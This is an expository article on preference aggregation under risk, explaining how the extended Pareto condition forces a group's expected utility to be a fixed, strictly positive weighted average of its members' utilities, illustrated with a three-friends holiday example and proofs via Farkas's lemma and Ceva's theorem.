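# Why Every Member Gets a Positive Weight: Extended Pareto and Group Preferences over Lotteries

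## What does it mean for a group to have preferences over lotteries?

Preference aggregation, a part of social choice theory, studies how the preferences of several people combine into one preference for the group. One branch concerns choice under risk, where the options are lotteries and every person and every group ranks them by expected utility. A condition called extended Pareto says that when two groups with no member in common agree about a pair of lotteries, the combined group agrees too. This condition and a few background assumptions imply that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with every member's weight above zero.

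### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a 60 per cent chance of $500 and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery. So does a mixture, such as playing one lottery if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, because the result is again a list of outcomes with probabilities. Everyone works with the same probabilities. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, point out that this is an assumption, which holds when the probabilities are objective, as they are for dice or a fair draw.

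Expected utility ranks lotteries by an average. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts how economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences in order to be rid of utility as a quantity, only for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to revive it almost at once in their work on games and risk. Their procedure attaches a number to each outcome and values a lottery at the mean of those numbers. Such numbers exist whenever a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms. (To "weakly prefer" p to q is to find p at least as good as q.)

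- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person weakly prefers one to the other, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who weakly prefers p to q, and q to r, weakly prefers p to r.
- Continuity: if someone strictly prefers p to q, a small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse this.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was.

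A ranking that satisfies all four axioms is called a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vN-M) preference. Suppose a coin toss gives r on tails whatever the person chooses, and either p or q on heads. Under independence, the choice depends only on how the person ranks p against q. Independence allows utilities to be averaged with the probabilities as weights, and it is also the axiom that people most often violate in experiments.

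Three friends, Ann, Ben and Cal, are considering a holiday together. Outcome O is no holiday, a is a week by the sea, b is a week in the mountains, and c is a longer trip to both. Ben cares only about the sea and Cal only about the mountains. Ann wants the longer trip and finds a or b alone no better than staying at home.

| | O | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
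| Cal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A coin toss between a and b has expected utility 0 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben and for Cal. A lottery that gives a 40 per cent chance of c and otherwise no holiday has expected utility 0.4 for each of them. Ben and Cal therefore prefer the coin toss, and Ann prefers the 40 per cent chance of c.

Different numbers could represent the same preferences as those in the table. If Ben's 0s became 20s and his 1s became 50s, the value of every lottery would be 30 times its old value plus 20, and Ben would rank all lotteries exactly as before. Squaring the numbers, however, can change the ranking. Someone with utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 prefers the middle outcome to a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. After squaring, the middle outcome is worth 0.25, less than the lottery's 0.4. Only multiplying by a positive number and adding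 a constant preserves every ranking of lotteries. This is what economists mean when they call utilities "unique up to positive affine transformations", the wording of *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026). Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures using different, arbitrary zeros and units.

Once the zero and the unit are chosen, a person's preferences determine their other utilities. *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) gives the worst outcome the value 0 and the best the value 1. The utility of an outcome x is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This does not compare one person with another, so the fact that Ben and Cal both have a 1 under c does not mean the long trip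 would please them equally.

Preferences over lotteries also reveal strength of preference only when there are at least three outcomes. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* notes that with two outcomes, only three expected-utility preferences are possible: preferring the first, preferring the second, or being indifferent.

### Coalitions and aggregation rules

A coalition is any non-empty set of members. The three friends form seven coalitions: three single people, three pairs and the whole group. Ten people form 1,023. An aggregation rule gives every coalition a preference, and the preference of a one-person coalition is that person's own. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) requires all of these to be vN-M preferences. Saying that a coalition "prefers" one lottery to another means only that the rule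 ranks the first above the second for that coalition, and doesn't imply that the group has a mind of its own.

A group's ranking of lotteries can represent different things. Baucells and Sarin describe a firm in which one "individual" may be the marketing department and another the research department, and the pair's preference is a compromise the two negotiate. If an outcome has utility 0.25 for one and 0.45 for the other, they might settle on 0.35, so as a pair they treat the outcome as equal to a 35 per cent chance of the best one. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, starts from voting, where many procedures first settle the preferences of smaller units, such as the states of a country, and then combine them. Dhillon also proves that, under the paper's conditions, a subgroup's preference is the one society as a whole would have if everybody outside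 the subgroup were indifferent between all the options, which gives the preference a meaning even if the subgroup never meets.

Requiring coalitions to satisfy the vN-M axioms is a substantial demand, and majority voting does not meet it. Suppose the three friends vote, and call the 40 per cent chance of the long trip L. Ann and Cal vote for L over the sea. Ann and Ben vote for L over the mountains. But Ben and Cal vote for a coin toss between the sea and the mountains over L. So the majority prefers L to either holiday, but prefers a coin toss between the two to L. A group with an expected utility function cannot have these preferences, because if the sea and the mountains each have less utility than L, so does the coin toss, whose utility is their average.

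A group might also be unable to rank some pairs of lotteries. In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) let coalitions have such incomplete preferences. The basic theorem assumes that all preferences are complete.

### Extended Pareto

So far, nothing connects one coalition's preferences with another's. A rule could have Ben and Cal as a pair like the sea but the three friends together hate it. Extended Pareto provides the connection. Let A and B be two disjoint coalitions, meaning they share no members, and let x and y be any two lotteries.

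- Weak part: if A and B both weakly prefer x to y, then so does their union.
- Strict part: if, in addition, one of them strictly prefers x to y, then so does their union.

Ben is indifferent between the long trip and the sea, while Ann strictly prefers the long trip. If the pair's preferences copied Ben's, the pair would be indifferent too. This satisfies the weak part, since whenever both of them weakly prefer x to y, Ben does, and so the pair does. But it violates the strict part, which requires the pair to strictly prefer the long trip because Ann does and Ben is indifferent. The weak part alone, called extended weak Pareto, therefore allows a group to ignore some of its members altogether.

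For two people, the extended Pareto rule reduces to the ordinary strong Pareto condition, because the only disjoint coalitions are the two individuals. If neither person prefers y to x and at least one prefers x to y, the pair prefers x to y. Baucells and Sarin note this, as does Dhillon.

The two conditions differ once there is a third person. Suppose Ben and Cal disagree about whether to holiday by the sea or in the mountains, and Ann is indifferent. The ordinary Pareto condition, applied to all three friends, doesn't determine which holiday the group should prefer. Under extended Pareto, Ben and Cal also have a preference as a pair. Suppose the pair strictly prefers the sea. Since the pair and Ann are disjoint coalitions and Ann is indifferent, the three of them together must strictly prefer the sea. Whatever the pair's preference between the two holidays, adding Ann does not change it.

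Each pair of disjoint coalitions adds its own constraint, so the number of constraints grows quickly with the size of the group. Two people form one such pair, three form 6, four form 25 and five form 90. Extended Pareto also implies the ordinary Pareto condition for groups of every size. If all three friends prefer x to y, then Ann and Ben do as a pair, and adding Cal extends that preference to the whole group. Baucells and Samet explain that the rule has this name because it implies the Pareto requirement that John Harsanyi used in his 1955 theorem on weighted sums of utilities.

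It matters that the coalitions are disjoint, because even a rule as even-handed as averaging would fail the condition if they could overlap. Suppose every coalition averages its members' utilities from the table, and compare the sea with L again. Ann and Ben together value the sea at 0.5 and L at 0.4, so they prefer the sea. Ben and Cal have the same averages and the same preference. But the three friends together value the sea at only one third, and they prefer L. The pairs' preference differs from the full group's because Ben's fondness for the sea counts twice, once in each pair.

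Baucells and Samet trace the extended Pareto condition to page 65 of a 1974 text on game theory in economics by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, nevertheless presents the axiom as new, and systematic study of it begins with that article. Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens returned to it in 1999, Baucells and Sarin applied it to decisions with several criteria, and Baucells and Shapley applied it to coalitions with incomplete preferences. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, who also credit Shapley and Shubik, identify it with the "combination axiom" that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler use in their theory of how people reason from past cases.

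### Minimal agreement and the common scale

Adding up utilities makes no sense while each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying Ben's utilities by a thousand doesn't change Ben's preferences, but it makes Ben dominate any sum. A small amount of agreement among members is enough to fix the scales. Minimal agreement assumes that every member ranks at least one common pair of lotteries strictly and in the same order. For convenience, Baucells and Sarin usually make the stronger assumption that everyone shares the same worst outcome and the same best one. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi need only the one pair, which can lie anywhere in people's rankings.

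The assumption that all members share at least one strict preference is mild, but it excludes any group with a member who is indifferent between everything, or with two members whose preferences are exact opposites. It can also fail when no two members are opposites. Suppose three people have utilities (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) for the same three outcomes. The utilities add up to 3 at every outcome, so in any move from one lottery to another the three gains add up to zero. All three people can therefore never gain at once, even though any two of them share a strict preference.

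Where minimal agreement holds, rescale each person's utility so that the agreed worse lottery has the value 0 and the agreed better one the value 1:

common-scale utility of x = (u(x) − u(worse)) / (u(better) − u(worse))

If a person's utilities are 10 for the agreed worse lottery, 25 for some outcome x and 40 for the agreed better lottery, the rescaled values are 0, 0.5 and 1. An outcome the person likes more than the better lottery gets a value above 1, and one they like less than the worse lottery gets a negative value.

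If two members strictly prefer the better lottery, then by the strict part of extended Pareto the pair does too. The same reasoning extends the preference from the pair and a third member to all three, and so on up to the whole group. Every coalition's preference therefore has exactly one utility on the common scale.

For Ann, Ben and Cal, we can use O and c as the agreed pair, and the table is already on the common scale. With O at 0 and c at 1 for everybody, a preference is determined by two numbers, the utilities of a and b. We can therefore plot each preference as a point in a plane, with the utility of the sea on the horizontal axis and that of the mountains on the vertical axis. Ann's preference is at (0, 0), Ben's is at (1, 0) and Cal's is at (0, 1), forming the corners of a right-angled triangle. Each pair of friends also has a point in the plane, as does the group of three.

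### The theorem, informally

The theorem also requires a condition called richness, which means that the members' common-scale utilities, seen as points, do not all lie on one line. The three friends satisfy it because their utilities are the corners of a triangle.

Suppose, then, that every coalition has a vN-M preference, that extended Pareto and minimal agreement hold, and that the members' points are rich in this sense. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that each member has a weight w, strictly greater than zero, such that the common-scale utility U of any coalition with k members is

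U(x) = (w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₖuₖ(x)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where u₁ to uₖ are the members' own common-scale utilities. The same weights serve for every coalition. They are also unique, except that one may multiply all of them by the same positive number.

If the three friends have equal weights, the group's point is (1/3, 1/3), so the group considers a week by the sea exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of the long trip. If Cal's weight is twice that of each of the others, the group's point moves to (1/4, 1/2), and the point for Ben and Cal as a pair is (1/3, 2/3). The theorem allows both sets of weights. Any positive weights put the group's point inside the triangle, not on its edges, and any point inside the triangle corresponds to some set of positive weights.

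The size of a weight depends on which agreed pair sets the scale. All three friends also strictly prefer a coin toss between the sea and the long trip to no holiday. The toss is worth 0.5 to Ann, 1 to Ben and 0.5 to Cal. If it replaces c as the agreed better lottery, Ann's and Cal's utilities double and Ben's stay the same. A group that weighted the friends equally before now weights Ann, Ben and Cal in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1, and its ranking of lotteries is unchanged. Changing the pair can change the ratio of the weights, but they all stay positive.

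## Why can't a member's weight be zero or negative?

Whenever two disjoint coalitions merge, the weak part of extended Pareto rules out negative weights and the strict part rules out zero weights. A series of such mergers can build any group from single individuals, so every member ends up with a positive weight.

For example, Ben's point is (1, 0) and Cal's is (0, 1), so both value a coin toss between the sea and the mountains at 0.5. They also both value a toss between the longer trip and no holiday at 0.5. Each therefore weakly prefers either toss to the other, so applying the weak part in both directions makes the pair indifferent too. The common scale puts the longer trip at 1 and no holiday at 0, so the second toss is worth 0.5 to the pair, and the first must be as well. The pair's utilities for the sea and the mountains therefore add up to 1, which puts the pair's point on the straight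 line through Ben's and Cal's points.

Ben strictly prefers the sea to no holiday and Cal is indifferent, so by the strict part of extended Pareto the pair strictly prefers the sea, and the pair's utility for the sea is above 0. Likewise, Cal strictly prefers the mountains to no holiday and Ben is indifferent, so the pair's utility for the mountains is also above 0. A point on that line with both coordinates above 0 lies strictly between Ben and Cal, so both have positive weights.

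### Negative weights and Farkas's lemma

Some pairs of coalitions don't have such convenient coin tosses, so the general proof uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result about when one list of numbers is a combination of others with no negative coefficients.

We give one outcome, such as no holiday, the utility 0. A coalition's utility is then a list of numbers, u, with one number for each of the other outcomes. We can picture this list as an arrow from the origin. A move from a lottery y to a lottery x is also a list, z, of the changes in those outcomes' probabilities, and we can picture it as an arrow too. The coalition's gain from the move is u·z, the sum of the products of the matching entries of u and z. This gain is positive if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is larger.

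Let A and B be disjoint coalitions with utilities u_A and u_B, and let u_AB be the utility of their union. The combinations αu_A + βu_B, with neither α nor β negative, fill a wedge between the arrows u_A and u_B, edges included. By Farkas's lemma, there are two possibilities:

- u_AB lies in the wedge, so that u_AB = αu_A + βu_B with α and β at least 0; or
- some move z has u_A·z ≥ 0 and u_B·z ≥ 0, but u_AB·z < 0.

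Suppose u_AB lies outside the wedge. Let p be the point of the wedge nearest to u_AB, and let z be the arrow from u_AB to p. If an arrow in the wedge formed an angle of more than 90 degrees with z, a small step from p in that arrow's direction would stay in the wedge and come closer to u_AB, which is impossible. So neither A nor B loses from z. The arrow p is itself at right angles to z, since otherwise a slightly longer or shorter p would be nearer to u_AB. Therefore u_AB·z = p·z − z·z = −z·z, which is negative. The flat surface through the origin at right angles to z separates the wedge from u_AB.

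To show that the second possibility violates the weak part, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi turn z into a pair of lotteries. They start from a lottery y that gives every outcome positive probability, then form a new lottery x by adding a multiple of z small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Both A and B weakly prefer x to y, but their union strictly prefers y to x, which the weak part forbids. So u_AB must lie in the wedge, and neither coalition's weight is negative.

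The weights can also be derived from a linear programme, which optimises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Here the programme finds the move that lowers the union's utility the most without lowering A's or B's. Under the weak part, the largest possible fall is zero. The duality theorem of linear programming then gives a non-negative number for each of the two limits, and these numbers are α and β. Mandler (2005), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism via linear programming*, uses a linear programme to prove Harsanyi's weighted-sum theorem, and adjusts the programme to obtain positive weights when the Pareto requirement is stronger.

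### Why the weight can't be zero

Farkas's lemma still allows u_AB to lie on an edge of the wedge, where one coalition has no weight. Suppose α = 0, so that the union's utility is a multiple of B's. If A and B have different preferences, they value some outcome differently on the common scale, say at 0.6 for B and 0.7 for A. Compare that outcome with a lottery that gives a 60 per cent chance of the agreed better lottery and otherwise the agreed worse one. B is indifferent between the two, and A strictly prefers the outcome. By the strict part of Extended Pareto, the union must strictly prefer it too. But if the union's utility were a multiple of B's, the union would be indifferent, so α cannot be zero.

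If the outcome were worth only 0.5 to A, A would strictly prefer the lottery and the same argument would apply. A value outside the range from 0 to 1 needs a slightly different comparison. For instance, if B values the outcome at 2, B is indifferent between the agreed better lottery and a 50-50 chance of the outcome or the agreed worse lottery. A is not indifferent, because A does not value the outcome at 2. Swapping the roles of A and B shows that β cannot be zero either.

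In mathematical terms, the condition on A and B is that u_A and u_B are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Any two different utilities on the common scale meet this condition, because both equal 1 at the agreed better lottery, so one can be a multiple of the other only if they are identical. If A and B have identical preferences, the union shares them, and any positive α and β that add up to 1 describe them correctly.

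Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's proof uses Farkas's lemma to exclude negative and zero weights in one step, but that step has a gap. If u_AB equals u_B, no move can lower the union's utility without lowering B's, so the lemma doesn't produce the contradiction they need. The separate comparison for the strict part fills the gap, and their theorem still holds.

On the common scale, α and β must add up to 1, because A, B and their union all value the agreed better lottery at 1. The union's utility is therefore a weighted average of the two coalitions' utilities, and its point lies on the line segment between theirs, never at an end unless the two points coincide. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call this property strict weighted averaging and prove that, under minimal agreement, it is equivalent to extended Pareto. It is easy to show that averaging implies extended Pareto. If neither A nor B loses from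 a move, a positive mixture of their gains can't be a loss, and if one of them gains, the mixture is a gain. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also prove a similar equivalence between extended weak Pareto and averaging that allows a weight of zero.

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show that the weights are positive by a different geometric argument, which also works when there are infinitely many outcomes. For two coalitions, A and B, each move between lotteries gives three numbers: the changes in utility for the union, for A and for B. Because lotteries can be mixed, the possible changes and their multiples form a line or a plane through the origin. The weak and strict parts together forbid any move in which neither A nor B loses and the union doesn't gain, unless all three changes are zero. Together with the origin, the forbidden changes fill a corner of the space,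 which the possible changes touch only at the origin. So some plane contains all the possible changes and has the rest of the corner strictly on one side. The equation of this plane gives the union's change as α times A's change plus β times B's, where α and β are strictly positive.

Two of their examples show that weaker conditions don't guarantee positive weights. In the first, two people have exactly opposite preferences, and the group ranks options by something neither of them cares about. The strict part never applies, because whenever one of them gains the other loses. Without the weak part or minimal agreement, the group's utility need not be a weighted sum of theirs. In the second example, one person is indifferent between all options, and the group's preferences are the reverse of the other person's. The group satisfies the requirement to follow its members whenever they all have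 the same strict preference, because they never do. It is also indifferent whenever both members are. Yet the other person's weight is negative. The strict part excludes this case because it applies when one person has a strict preference and the other is indifferent.

### One mixture for all lotteries

Because α and β are the same for every lottery, two people's compromise on one outcome determines their compromise on all the others. Baucells and Sarin illustrate this with two people whose utilities for four sums of money are as follows.

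| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose they agree that $500 is worth 0.55 to them as a pair. They could not have agreed on 0.50, because the first person is indifferent between $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, while the second strictly prefers the $500, so the pair must strictly prefer it too. Similarly, 0.75 is too high. The value 0.55 is one fifth of the way from 0.50 to 0.75, so the first person has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The pair's utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

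They might choose 0.32 for $200, which also lies between their individual values and could seem a fair way to make up for a compromise on $500 that favoured the first person. But consider two lotteries. P gives a 60 per cent chance of $500 and otherwise nothing. Q gives a 75 per cent chance of $200, a 12 per cent chance of $1,000 and a 13 per cent chance of nothing.

| Expected utility | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
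| First person | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Second person | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Pair, if $200 is worth 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Pair, if $200 is worth 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Both people prefer P. The pair also prefers P if its utility for $200 is 0.24, but at 0.32 it prefers Q, which violates extended Pareto. The move from Q to P is an example of the z in Farkas's lemma, because each person gains 0.03 from it while the pair loses 0.03 if its utility for $200 is 0.32.

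Comparing P and Q reveals the mistake only if the pair values $200 at more than 0.28, the value at which P and Q would tie. A different comparison shows that the value must be exactly 0.24. Suppose one lottery gives a two-thirds chance of $500 and otherwise nothing, and another gives a five-sixths chance of $200 and otherwise $1,000. Each lottery is worth 1/3 to the first person and 1/2 to the second. Both people are indifferent, so the pair must be too. With $500 at 0.55, the first lottery is worth about 0.367 to the pair, and the second is worth the same only if $200 is worth 0.24.

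The same restriction applies when people compromise on criteria. Baucells and Sarin describe two people who judge options by two criteria, whose importance adds up to 1. One gives the first criterion 0.8 and the other gives it 0.6. If they settle on 0.75, which is closer to the first person's view, they must give the second criterion 0.25, which is also closer to that person's view. They can't give the second criterion 0.35 to even things out.

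Still, some compromises can look more generous than others. If two people meet halfway on how much to pay for a cleaner environment, the amount they should pay for better health and safety is generally not halfway between their individual amounts. Willingness to pay is the value of the improvement divided by the value of money, and mixing two people's utilities in fixed proportions doesn't mix these ratios in fixed proportions. Baucells and Sarin advise people to agree on several values, check them for consistency and look at the resulting ranking of options. If the ranking shows that one of them has given up too much, they can change the original agreement.

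### From coalitions to individuals

To find the weights of the three friends, split the group into Ann and Ben on one side and Cal on the other. Suppose the group's utility is 0.6 times the pair's utility plus 0.4 times Cal's. Then split the pair. If Ann and Ben each have half of the pair's weight, the group's utility is

0.3 × Ann's + 0.3 × Ben's + 0.4 × Cal's

and the group's point is (0.3, 0.4). The same method works for a group of any size. Whenever a new member joins a coalition, the merger multiplies the existing members' weights by a positive fraction and gives the newcomer a positive fraction too. After nine mergers, all ten members of a ten-person group have positive weights. Baucells and Samet use a similar induction on the size of the coalition for groups that can't rank every pair of lotteries. Nothing in this argument needs richness, which matters only for showing that the weights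 are the same in every coalition.

If Cal's weight were zero, the group's point would be the same as Ann and Ben's, and the group would value the mountains at 0, the same as no holiday. Ann and Ben are indifferent between the mountains and no holiday, both individually and as a pair, while Cal strictly prefers the mountains. The strict part of extended Pareto therefore requires the three friends together to strictly prefer the mountains, so the group's indifference would violate it.

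A negative weight fails on the same comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a weight of 0.6 and Cal has −0.2. The group then values the mountains at −0.2 and strictly prefers no holiday. But Ann and Ben, as a pair, are indifferent and so weakly prefer the mountains, and Cal weakly prefers them too. This breaks even the weak part of extended Pareto. A weight of −0.001 would also fail, because the group would still strictly prefer no holiday.

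Each friend has a comparison like this one, in which the other two friends are indifferent. The table shows the gain in expected utility from choosing the first option over the second.

| Comparison | Ann | Ben | Cal | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains over no holiday | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cal's weight |
| Sea over no holiday | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ben's weight |
| Toss between longer trip and no holiday over toss between sea and mountains | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | half of Ann's weight |

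The weights in the last column add up to 1. In each row, the strict part requires the group to gain, so the weight must be positive. Baucells and Samet use the term "individual prospects" for the condition that every member has such a comparison. They prove that it holds exactly when no member's utility is a combination of the others'.

Larger groups often lack these comparisons. Suppose a fourth friend, Dan, values both the sea and the mountains at 0.5. Dan's utility is the average of Ben's and Cal's, so any pair of lotteries that leaves Ben and Cal indifferent also leaves Dan indifferent. But the other three can be indifferent as a coalition even when Dan is not. With equal weights, the coalition of Ann, Ben and Cal is indifferent between the sea and a one-in-three chance of the longer trip, while Dan strictly prefers the sea. By the strict part, the four friends together must also strictly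 prefer the sea, so adding Dan must change the group's preference.

If all four members have equal weights, the group's point is (3/8, 3/8). Weights of 1/4 for Ann, 3/8 for Ben, 3/8 for Cal and zero for Dan produce the same point, so a zero weight for Dan doesn't prove that the group ignores him. Finding out whether it does requires comparing the preference of all four with that of the other three.

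## Why does a member carry the same weight into every coalition?

Each merger of two coalitions has its own mixture, and nothing so far requires these mixtures to be consistent with one another. Ann and Ben might have equal weights as a pair, while Ann has twice Ben's weight once Cal joins them. Every weight would be positive, but Ann would have a separate weight in each coalition rather than a single weight across all of them. Extended Pareto and richness together rule this out.

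The full theorem of Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assumes that every coalition has a vN-M preference and that minimal agreement and richness hold. Under these assumptions, an aggregation rule satisfies extended Pareto if and only if each member i has a single positive weight, w(i), and every coalition's utility is the average of its members' utilities with these weights.

If such weights exist, extended Pareto follows quickly. Let w(A) be the total weight of the members of a coalition A. When A merges with a disjoint coalition B, A's share in the average is w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)) and B has the rest. Both shares are positive, so this is a strict weighted average, which implies extended Pareto. Coalition A therefore counts like a single member with weight w(A). Baucells and Sarin use this fact to let whole departments bargain with each other. Proving the converse, that extended Pareto implies fixed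 weights, takes more work.

### Three members and Ceva's theorem

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have weights 2, 1 and 1. The coalitions then have the following points, with the utility of the sea first and the utility of the mountains second.

| Coalition | Point |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | (1/3, 0) |
| Ann and Cal | (0, 1/3) |
| Ben and Cal | (1/2, 1/2) |
| All three | (1/4, 1/4) |

Any one of the three friends can be the last to join, so the trio can form in three ways. Each way puts the trio's point on the segment between the last friend's point and the point for the other two as a pair. The point (1/4, 1/4) lies on all three segments. It is halfway from Ann to (1/2, 1/2), three quarters of the way from Ben to (0, 1/3), and three quarters of the way from Cal to (1/3, 0).

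Three segments that join the corners of a triangle to the opposite sides don't usually share a point. Ceva's theorem, a seventeenth-century result in geometry, gives the condition under which they do. Each segment cuts one side of the triangle into two pieces. Go round the triangle in one direction and, on each side, divide the length of the first piece by the length of the second. The segments meet exactly when the three ratios multiply to 1. Since a pair's point lies nearer to the member with more weight, each ratio of lengths is also a ratio of weights, and the condition becomes

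(Ben's weight ÷ Ann's) × (Cal's weight ÷ Ben's) × (Ann's weight ÷ Cal's) = 1

where each ratio comes from the two people's preference as a pair. In the example the ratios are 1/2, 1 and 2. If Ann and Cal had equal weights as a pair, the last ratio would be 1 and the product only 1/2. Their point would then be (0, 1/2), and the segment from Ben to that point would pass through (1/4, 3/8), missing the place where the other two segments cross. No preference of the trio could satisfy extended Pareto.

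Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi reach the same conclusion by algebra. The friends' points form a triangle, so each point inside it is a mixture of the three corners in exactly one way. Let a, b and c be the shares of Ann, Ben and Cal in the trio's utility. That utility is also a mixture of Cal's utility and the utility of Ann and Ben as a pair. Mixing in Cal's utility multiplies Ann's and Ben's shares in the pair by the same fraction, so the ratio of a to b equals the ratio of their weights as a pair. The same holds for b and c and for a and c. The three ratios b/a, c/b and a/c multiply to 1, and a, b and c serve as weights for every coalition of the three friends.

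So when Cal joins Ann and Ben, their shares of the total weight shrink, but the ratio between their weights stays the same. The same is true for any newcomer whose point is off the line through Ann's and Ben's.

### No arbitrage

Baucells and Shapley describe this restriction as a "no arbitrage" condition. Baucells and Sarin explain it through a "utility comparison rate", which is the number of units of one person's utility that a pair treats as equal to one unit of the other's. If Ann has a weight of 2 and Ben has a weight of 1, half a unit for Ann offsets one unit for Ben. If one unit for Ben also offsets one unit for Cal, then half a unit for Ann must offset one unit for Cal. The same rule applies to exchange rates. If a pound buys 1.20 euros and a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a pound must buy 1.32 dollars, or traders could make money by exchanging the three currencies in a circle.

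A group with inconsistent rates could end up in a similar cycle. Suppose again that Ann and Ben have weights of 2 and 1 as a pair, and that Cal has equal weight when paired with either of them. The table lists four lotteries over the holidays, with the friends' expected utilities in the last three columns.

| | O | a | b | c | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
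| L2 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| L3 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| L4 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

From L1 to L2, Ann loses 0.05 and Ben gains 0.10. As a pair they are indifferent, because Ann's weight is twice Ben's. Cal is also indifferent, so by the weak part of extended Pareto, applied in both directions, the trio is indifferent between L1 and L2. From L2 to L3, Ben loses 0.10 and Cal gains 0.10. They are indifferent as a pair, and so is Ann. From L3 to L4, Cal loses 0.10 and Ann gains 0.10. They are indifferent as a pair, and so is Ben. The trio must therefore be indifferent among all four lotteries.

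But L4 is better than L1 for Ann and no different for Ben or Cal. The strict part therefore requires the trio to strictly prefer L4, which contradicts the trio's indifference between the two. If Ann and Cal had weights of 2 and 1, Cal's loss of 0.10 in the last step would offset a gain of only 0.05 for Ann, so Ann would be back at 0.25 and the contradiction would disappear.

### Larger groups

When no member's utility is a combination of the others', the algebra for three people works for any number. Baucells and Samet use it even when some coalitions can't rank every pair of lotteries. In the simpler case of complete preferences, the whole group's utility can be written as a mixture of its members' utilities in exactly one way. It is also a mixture of a subgroup's utility and the utility of the remaining members as a group, so the subgroup's members have the same relative weights in the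 whole group's mixture as in the subgroup's own.

Ten utilities can be independent in this sense only if there are at least eleven outcomes, and a committee of ten often has fewer to choose from. The proof by Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, which adapts an earlier proof about beliefs, needs only three members whose points form a triangle.

The first step is to define the weights. One member, such as Ann, gets a weight of 1. If Ann and Ben as a pair have the utility λ × Ann's + (1 − λ) × Ben's, then Ben's weight is (1 − λ)/λ, and everybody else's weight is defined the same way. This doesn't work for someone with exactly Ann's preferences, because that person and Ann will have the same preference as a pair whatever their weights. The missing ratio comes from a pair that includes a third person with different preferences.

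The next step is to check that these weights give the right point for every coalition, starting with pairs and trios and then adding one member at a time. Take a coalition of four whose points are not all on one line, and suppose the weights are already correct for all smaller coalitions. Remove one member. The coalition's point lies on the segment between that member and the remaining three, and so does the point that the weights predict. Remove a different member to get a second segment. The members can be chosen so that the two segments lie on different lines, which cross only once, so the actual point and the predicted point must be the same. (If a member's point coincides with that of the other three, there is no segment to draw, but then the coalition's point must be there too.)

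Baucells and Sarin use Desargues' theorem, another seventeenth-century result, to explain the step from three people to four. Four people can split into two coalitions in seven ways, so the group's point has to lie on seven segments. Suppose the fourth person is Eve, whose point is not on a line with any two of the other three. One triangle has corners at the points for Ann, for Ann and Ben, and for Ann, Ben and Cal. The other has corners at the points for Ben, Cal and Eve, for Cal and Eve, and for Eve. When extended, the corresponding sides of the two triangles meet at Ben's point, at Cal's point and at the point for Ben and Cal as a pair. These three points are on one line, because a pair's point is always between its members'. By Desargues' theorem, the three lines that join corresponding corners of the triangles therefore pass through a single point. One of these lines joins Ann to the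 other three, one joins Ann and Ben to Cal and Eve, and one joins the first three to Eve. They cross at the point for the group of four. A second use of the theorem shows that the segment joining the pair Ann and Cal to the pair Ben and Eve also passes through this point.

Neither method works directly for a coalition whose members are all on one line. Dan, who values the sea and the mountains at 0.5 each, is on the line between Ben and Cal, so all the segments between members of this trio lie along that line and never cross at a single point. We can find the trio's point by using Ann, who is off the line. Suppose Dan has weight 2, and Ann, Ben and Cal still have weights 2, 1 and 1. The point for all four friends is (1/3, 1/3), which lies on the segment from Ann to the trio's point. The line from Ann through (1/3, 1/3) meets the line through Ben, Dan and Cal only at (1/2, 1/2), so that must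 be the trio's point.

The weights are unique for a similar reason. Three members whose points form a triangle have only one possible set of ratios between their weights. Every other member forms a triangle with at least two of those three, which fixes the remaining ratios.

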